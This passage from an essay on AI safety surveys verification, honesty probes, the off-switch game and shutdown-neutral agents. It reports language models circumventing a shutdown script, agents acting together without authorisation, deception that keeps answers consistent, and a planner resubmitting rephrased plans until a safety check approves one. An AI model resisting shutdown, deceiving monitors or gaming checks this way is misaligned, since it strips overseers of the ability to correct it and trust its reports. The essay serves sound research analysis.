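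Dalrymple and colleagues have a better answer, though they were not replying to Wang. They accept that a guarantee holds only relative to a world model, but point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so an engineer can test, for example, whether the ramp can carry the 800 kilograms assumed in the robot's certificate.

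Wang also said that fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee its safety, but would make it as unintelligent as an ordinary computer. This is less of a problem if the verifier is separate from the agent, because the robot can keep learning while a fixed check approves or rejects each of its plans. But the check has to reflect changes in the world. If someone installs a new door, the world model has to include it, and an engineer has to verify that change before the robot can rely on it, a step that Wang is right to say depends on evidence.

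### The two programmes in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann writes that the programme's original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA would make the programme's mathematical tools broader and more powerful instead of funding specialised AI systems that could use them.

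ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* records that the agency then cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director. ARIA now plans to demonstrate the tools in cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to start because a program's code already formally describes much of what it will do, whereas nobody has an equally exact description of a warehouse with people in it. But success in cybersecurity would be only weak evidence that the method can cover an AI that acts in the physical world.

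Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without goals of its own and that could monitor AI agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it has since received C$300 million from the two countries' governments to pay for more researchers and computing power.

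LawZero's safety case for this system, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026), describes two main design choices. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", as the warehouse robot did when it weighed its map against its log. It can therefore learn from millions of contradictory documents without contradicting itself. Second, training never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers, so it has no incentive to manipulate the people who read them.

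LawZero argues that a predictor of this kind could cause serious harm only by coordinating dishonesty across many separate answers. Since nothing in the training pushes it towards that, the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small under the safety case's stated conditions. This argument is about a training method, and training only approximately fits a real system to its objective, so somebody still has to check that the real system meets those conditions.

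### Reading beliefs from consistent answers

Checking whether a predictor is honest requires a way to find out what it believes. This is hard when its answers change with the wording of a question, as those of the robot's front end did. If a model gave the same answer to every version of a question, its beliefs would be easier to identify. Several researchers have searched inside networks for whatever behaves consistently, hoping that this is what the network believes.

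Collin Burns and colleagues did this in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Is corridor B open? Yes" and "Is corridor B open? No". They then trained a simple probe to read the network's activations for each text and give the probability that the text is true. They did not give the probe any correct answers. Instead, training minimised

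(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²,

where p₁ is the probe's figure for the "yes" text and p₂ its figure for the "no" text. The first term penalises figures that break the laws of probability. The second penalises indecision, because a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise get a perfect score.

| "Yes" text | "No" text | Penalty for incoherence | Penalty for indecision | Total |
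|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Burns and colleagues also adjusted the activations so that the probe could not simply detect the words "yes" and "no". On average, their probes answered questions more accurately than the models did when asked directly, and they remained accurate even when a misleading prompt led a model to give wrong answers. A probe that reverses every answer gets the same score, so somebody must use a few known facts to tell which of the two is right.

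In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that the problem goes much further. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the supervisor asked it before noon. For morning questions, it would give 1 to the "yes" text and 0 to the "no" text, and for afternoon questions it would do the opposite. Its two figures would always sum to 1 and it would never be undecided, so its penalty would be zero, even though it contained no information about corridors.

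This proof allows any probe, however complex, but a simple probe might be unable to detect the time of day, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested simple probes. When they added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to each question, the probes often learned to detect the word instead of the answer. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned to detect her opinion.

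The example of Alice is more worrying because a language model has to represent what many people believe to predict what they will write, and each person's beliefs may be consistent. The robot's map and log are also each internally consistent, so a probe trained on the robot could settle on what the map shows even when the corridor is closed. Consistency cannot determine which set of beliefs guides the network's actions or which is true.

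In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used a richer test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They searched for the true-or-false labels that best fitted together across a whole set of claims. A set of labels scored well if the model could predict each label from all the others, and lost points for each logical contradiction, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. They then trained the model on the labels it had produced. On tasks such as checking solutions to maths problems and recognising common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels.

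The search finds whichever distinction is most natural to the model. That is often the distinction between true and false, but the method failed when Wen and colleagues tried to use it to label poems by an arbitrary preference for those that mention the sun. The method could also confirm a shared error. If a model had absorbed a false claim, like the baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted, labels that treated it as true might well be easier to predict from one another than those that treated it as false.

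A capable system could deceive its supervisor while keeping its answers consistent. A coherent world model would make this easier, because the system could work out what else would be true if its lie were true. A supervisor who gets contradictory answers about corridor B knows that at least one of them is wrong, but if all the answers agree that the corridor is open, someone still has to check it.

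## Safety properties that depend on doubt and incompleteness

If a robot wrongly believes that a corridor is open, checking the corridor helps only if the robot then accepts the correction. Some researchers expect an agent to accept correction more readily if it doubts its own reasoning, is unsure what people want, or has no preference about when people switch it off. An agent can have any of these properties without contradicting itself. Other researchers make the bolder claim that contradictory beliefs or motives would themselves make an AI safer.

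### Doubt about one's own reasoning

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus imagined a powerful computer whose programmers tell it to maximise human pleasure. It responds by putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that no superintelligent system would do this. He thinks such stories assume what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A system that follows the doctrine can reach uncertain conclusions, but it never considers that the reasoning behind them may be wrong, whatever objections people raise.

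Loosemore points out that a superintelligent AI would know many reasons to doubt itself. Abstract concepts such as happiness have no clear boundaries. The AI's probabilities may be wrong. Its limited resources also force it to cut searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped. If the AI knows this but acts as though its conclusions could not be wrong, its knowledge contradicts its behaviour. Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

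He favours a design called "swarm relaxation", in which many small components influence one another through weak constraints. The system tries to satisfy each constraint but can break it when others outweigh it. The components keep adjusting until they settle, and the system's goals work in the same way. Suppose that "make people happy" favours the dopamine drip with a weight of 5. Four constraints count against the drip with a weight of 2 each, because people object to it, it requires force, it damages their health and the programmers never intended it. The total against is 8, so the system rejects the drip. If the programmers had forgotten one of these constraints, the total would be 6 and the system would still reject it.

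This protects against isolated mistakes but not against a mistake that affects every constraint. If training gave all four constraints a weight of 1, the total weight against the drip would be 4 and the system would choose it. Loosemore notes that about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, namely people, already existed in 2014, while nobody had built a general AI of the logical kind. But some people carry out cruel plans even after hearing every objection.

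*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, denies that Yudkowsky, one of Loosemore's main targets, accepts the doctrine. In Yudkowsky's view, the AI would listen to the protests and fully understand that its programmers did not want the drip, but it would go ahead because nobody had programmed it to want what they want.

Suppose a warehouse robot's goal is to move as many pallets as possible, though its owner meant it to move only the pallets that customers had ordered. The robot can believe that its owner did not intend this goal and still keep it, because the belief is about the owner and does not contradict the goal of moving pallets. If the robot doubts its map, it has a reason to check the map, since a wrong one would slow it down. But doubting what its owner intended gives it no reason to change its behavior, unless it already aims to do what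 the owner intended.

Although Loosemore criticizes logical AI, his argument also relies on consistency, because it works only if the AI cannot tolerate a conflict between what it knows about itself and how it acts. A system that tolerates contradictions might keep believing that it makes mistakes while acting as if it did not.

Loosemore suggests adding code that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them first. This is a good objection if the check is a rule the AI has to follow rather than another quantity to maximise. But the programmers have to write or train the check while the AI is still too simple to understand what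 they mean. A later, more intelligent version could understand them, but it would correct an early mistake only if the early version had already given it that aim.

Experiments on shutdown give some evidence about whether current models misunderstand instructions or disregard them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions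 explained how to let the shutdown happen.

Those models seem to have misunderstood the request, as Loosemore would expect. But the task gave them no strong reason to refuse once the request was clear, so the result is weak evidence about an AI whose goal conflicts with its instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory (the record of an agent's actions on a task) into a shutdown test, which should help researchers vary the circumstances.

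### Doubt about what people want

An AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences but is unsure what they are has a reason to take objections seriously. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with one robot and one person. The robot has a plan and can carry it out without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

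Suppose the warehouse robot plans to rearrange the shelves overnight. It has a credence of 0.7 that this would be worth 10 points to its supervisor and 0.3 that it would cost her 15. If she always makes the right decision, the robot's options are worth:

- acting immediately: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5
- proposing the plan and waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- switching itself off: 0

The robot waits for the person's decision, even though it thinks the plan is probably good, because it can learn something about the plan from that decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, the robot never does better by disabling its off switch, and it does strictly better by waiting if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

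Real supervisors make mistakes. If a supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting for her decision is worth 7(1 − e) − 4.5e, or 7 − 11.5e. This falls to 2.5, the value of acting alone, when e is about 0.39, and at higher error rates the robot does better by bypassing her. Only a supervisor who sometimes blocks good plans can give the robot a reason to bypass her, because one who approves everything still leaves it with 2.5.

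Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Their calculations assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

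This robot is uncertain but coherent. Its credences sum to 1, it predicts how its supervisor will respond, and it maximises expected value. It waits because it gives the harmful outcome some credence, and breaking the laws of probability would not make it more willing to wait. Its doubt does not have to be a single number either. A robot that chose by the worst case in a credal set would also defer to a faultless supervisor, unless the set ruled out harm entirely.

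Unfortunately, the robot's deference fades as it learns. The table shows what happens as it becomes more confident that the plan is good.

| Credence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless supervisor | Error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 0.90 | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

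This does little harm if the robot's confidence is justified. But suppose it considers only theories in which the supervisor cares only about speed and breakages, when she also cares about noise that keeps the neighbours awake. After enough experience, the robot will be almost certain that its plan is good, and it will treat her objection as a mistake. The standard guarantees about Bayesian learning don't prevent this, because they assume that one of the robot's theories is true.

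Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than its evidence supports is less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of options it has. But too little doubt is dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore warns against building AI on machine learning models that do not account for uncertainty.

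The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide. The warehouse robot could lock its control panel, read the supervisor's emails and only then move the shelves.

Thorstad uses similar reasoning to argue that shutdown may be less difficult than many people fear. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about human preferences should respond to it. He compares this to his dog, which finds things it wants to eat on walks but drops them when he asks. The comparison is reasonable for an agent that already cares what people want, but an agent that cares only about moving pallets needs another reason to stop.

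### No preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if it has the wrong goal. A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, and its length is the number of steps the agent completes before then. Thornley wants to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Between trajectories of different lengths, the agent would have a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

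In his example, an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip in the first step but is much more likely to reach a second step.

| Choice | Total if shutdown follows one step | Total if shutdown follows two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

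An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. Whether it runs for one step or two, it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown, so it doesn't resist.

Thornley derives this behaviour from the preferential gap by assuming that an agent will not give up anything it values to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, a property he calls "Neutrality". If an ice cream shop chose your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you had no preference between the flavours, you would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between trajectory lengths will not give up paperclips to make a longer trajectory more likely. Resisting shutdown almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent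 could have spent on paperclips, so a neutral agent will almost never resist.

In this proposal, only the agent's preferences are incomplete. Its world model can be as complete as any other agent's, and Thornley needs its credences to be coherent. If the agent thought that only one of its choices made some length impossible, Neutrality would not apply, and it might choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent would not give any length a credence of 0, because it could then never learn that it was wrong and would accept ruinous bets. He therefore relies on a Dutch book argument about credences, although he rejects the claim that similar theorems force an agent's preferences to be complete.

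Neutrality doesn't settle a choice when each option is better at a different length. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 in the next step. The first option is better if shutdown follows one step, and the second if it follows two. Under Thornley's additional rule, the agent adds up an option's utilities for all possible lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. If each dollar counts equally at both lengths, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. This rule lets the agent make long-term plans, but the agent would make the same choice if there were a 99 percent chance of shutdown after the first step, when the second option would earn an average of only $0.03. Designers could reduce this problem by training the agent to give some lengths more weight, but the weights would stay the same when the agent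 learned more about when shutdown was likely.

The added rule can also favour resistance. Thornley considers an agent that would take surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its power, and would then expect to make ten paperclips in the second step. Measured in paperclips, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10. He replies that surviving after very weak resistance would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist as weakly as possible, which in his example raises its chance of a second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. That small increase is reassuring, but it depends on what the agent believes about itself.

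Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents have a high "safety tax", meaning that they lose a lot of performance in exchange for safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect two. An ordinary agent presses the button. An agent trained to be perfectly neutral between the two lengths chooses each half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and its loss would keep growing without limit as the longer run's reward increased.

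Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who argues that he should not pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. That argument ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail. Thornley anticipates this kind of comparison and replies that the reasoning fails for a person because the person prefers one outcome to the other, whereas his agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. This shows that the agent is not acting against its own preferences, but its user may still want the extra coins.

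Often the user can keep the agent running, so little usefulness is lost. The loss is larger when an agent has to protect its own operation to be useful. For example, if a designer counted a flat battery as a shutdown, a delivery robot would not give up even one delivery to recharge, unless recharging also helped it within a run of the same length.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward for training such agents. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since used it in small grid worlds, where their agents were close to perfectly neutral and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. The method can therefore work in simple settings, where the lengths and coins are easy to count.

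*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining doubt about goals with incomplete preferences. It treats shutdown as part of a game in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences it must infer. Every action comes with a yes-or-no instruction to shut down, and preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task must not depend on each other.

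### Whether contradictions prevent sustained harm

A harmful plan may take a long time to carry out, so an AI with conflicting beliefs or goals might undermine its own work before finishing. On this view, incoherent systems cause accidents but do not consistently pursue a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail in roughly this way.

Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the AI has a 1 percent chance of ruining it by acting on a conflicting belief. Its chance of finishing is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 percent. But a useful task of the same length would fail just as often, so nobody would trust the AI with long tasks. If its developers teach it to notice and correct its errors, it will also become better at carrying out harmful plans. The protection is therefore weakest in the systems capable enough to be most dangerous. The exception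 would be if contradictions disrupted harmful plans more than useful ones, but nothing in this argument suggests that they would.

The contradictions may also be irrelevant to the plan. A robot with conflicting records about corridor B can pursue a wrong goal for months on the other side of the warehouse. In 2026, developers and outside investigators reported that groups of AI agents had acted together without authorisation, so any contradictions in those agents did not prevent it.

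A single accident can also be catastrophic, for example if an AI that controls a chemical plant opens the wrong valve. It still helps designers to distinguish accidents from the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, because backup systems and limits on irreversible actions work better against random errors than against an AI that keeps looking for a way around them.

### Conflicting motives

Goertzel, in *Evolving Deeply Ethical and Joyously Conscious AGI systems*, argues that an ethical AI must be able to hold motives that seem to contradict each other, such as accepting the world as it is and working to reduce suffering. He proposes organising an AI's motives along two axes. One runs from a strong sense of being a separate self to identification with something larger, and the other from acceptance to compassion. The AI would evaluate every situation from each of the four resulting perspectives.

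In one of Goertzel's examples, an AI companion called Aria advises David, whose husband Carl plans to enhance his mind radically. David does not want to do the same, but he fears losing his marriage. Carl tells him that almost nobody who enhances regrets it, but David cannot be sure whether to trust preferences he would acquire only afterwards. Goertzel represents "David should enhance" with separate numbers for the evidence for and against it, as in his work on paraconsistent logic.

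Goertzel then turns the perspectives' evaluations into complex numbers, which add like arrows. Two arrows of length 1 make an arrow of length 2 if they point the same way, and cancel out if they point in opposite directions. He calls agreement between the perspectives "resonance", and wants the AI to prefer actions with high resonance. He expects such an AI to avoid manipulating people without any rule against it, because the perspectives that favour acceptance would count against manipulation.

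An AI that recorded only the balance of evidence might treat a serious dilemma like a trivial choice, whereas one that recorded the evidence for and against separately could ask a person for help. But reasons for and against the same action do not contradict each other. "Enhancing would save the marriage" and "enhancing would violate David's values" can both be true, and a coherent agent can weigh them.

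Goertzel's other example is an AI that guides the world economy and must either upgrade itself, with a 2 percent risk of becoming unstable, or wait, with a similar risk that terrorists destroy it. Upgrading would make it much better at detecting terrorists. He sees this as a dilemma in which either choice involves a real loss. A coherent agent that maximised expected value could accept that and still upgrade, if it judged the two risks equally bad. People might reasonably want to make this decision themselves, but that concerns who has authority over the AI, not whether its motives conflict.

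Resonance also measures only agreement. If training gave all four perspectives the same mistaken view of manipulation, they would agree on it. A swarm relaxation system could similarly give too little weight to every objection. Goertzel describes the work as early-stage and calls the simulations "existence proofs, not AGI implementations". The simulations cannot show that a capable AI with this design would refuse to manipulate people.

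### Unpredictability and manipulation

An agent that acts on different beliefs in different contexts is hard to test. Suppose the robot has 20 pairs of conflicting records, and the context determines which record in each pair it uses. The records can combine in over a million ways, and each test covers only one. A consistent robot with a wrong map makes the same wrong turn every time, so a tester who sees the error once can correct the map. If Wang is right that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that learns, developers will have to rely heavily on tests, and contradictions would make those tests less informative.

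Contradictions also let other people control the robot. Suppose a thief wants a pallet to go up the ramp, past an unlocked door, and knows that the word "shut" makes the robot use its log. He can make the robot take the ramp by asking it, just before it chooses a route, whether corridor B is shut. He does not have to lie to the robot or change its records.

The robot's own planner can exploit contradictions in the same way. Suppose it must submit each plan to the language front end for a safety check, and the front end wrongly approves a dangerous plan in one out of five phrasings. If the planner submits ten phrasings and the approvals are independent, the probability of at least one approval is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A designer could prevent this by requiring approval for every phrasing. The robot's beliefs could still be inconsistent, but it would have to pass a consistency check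 before acting.
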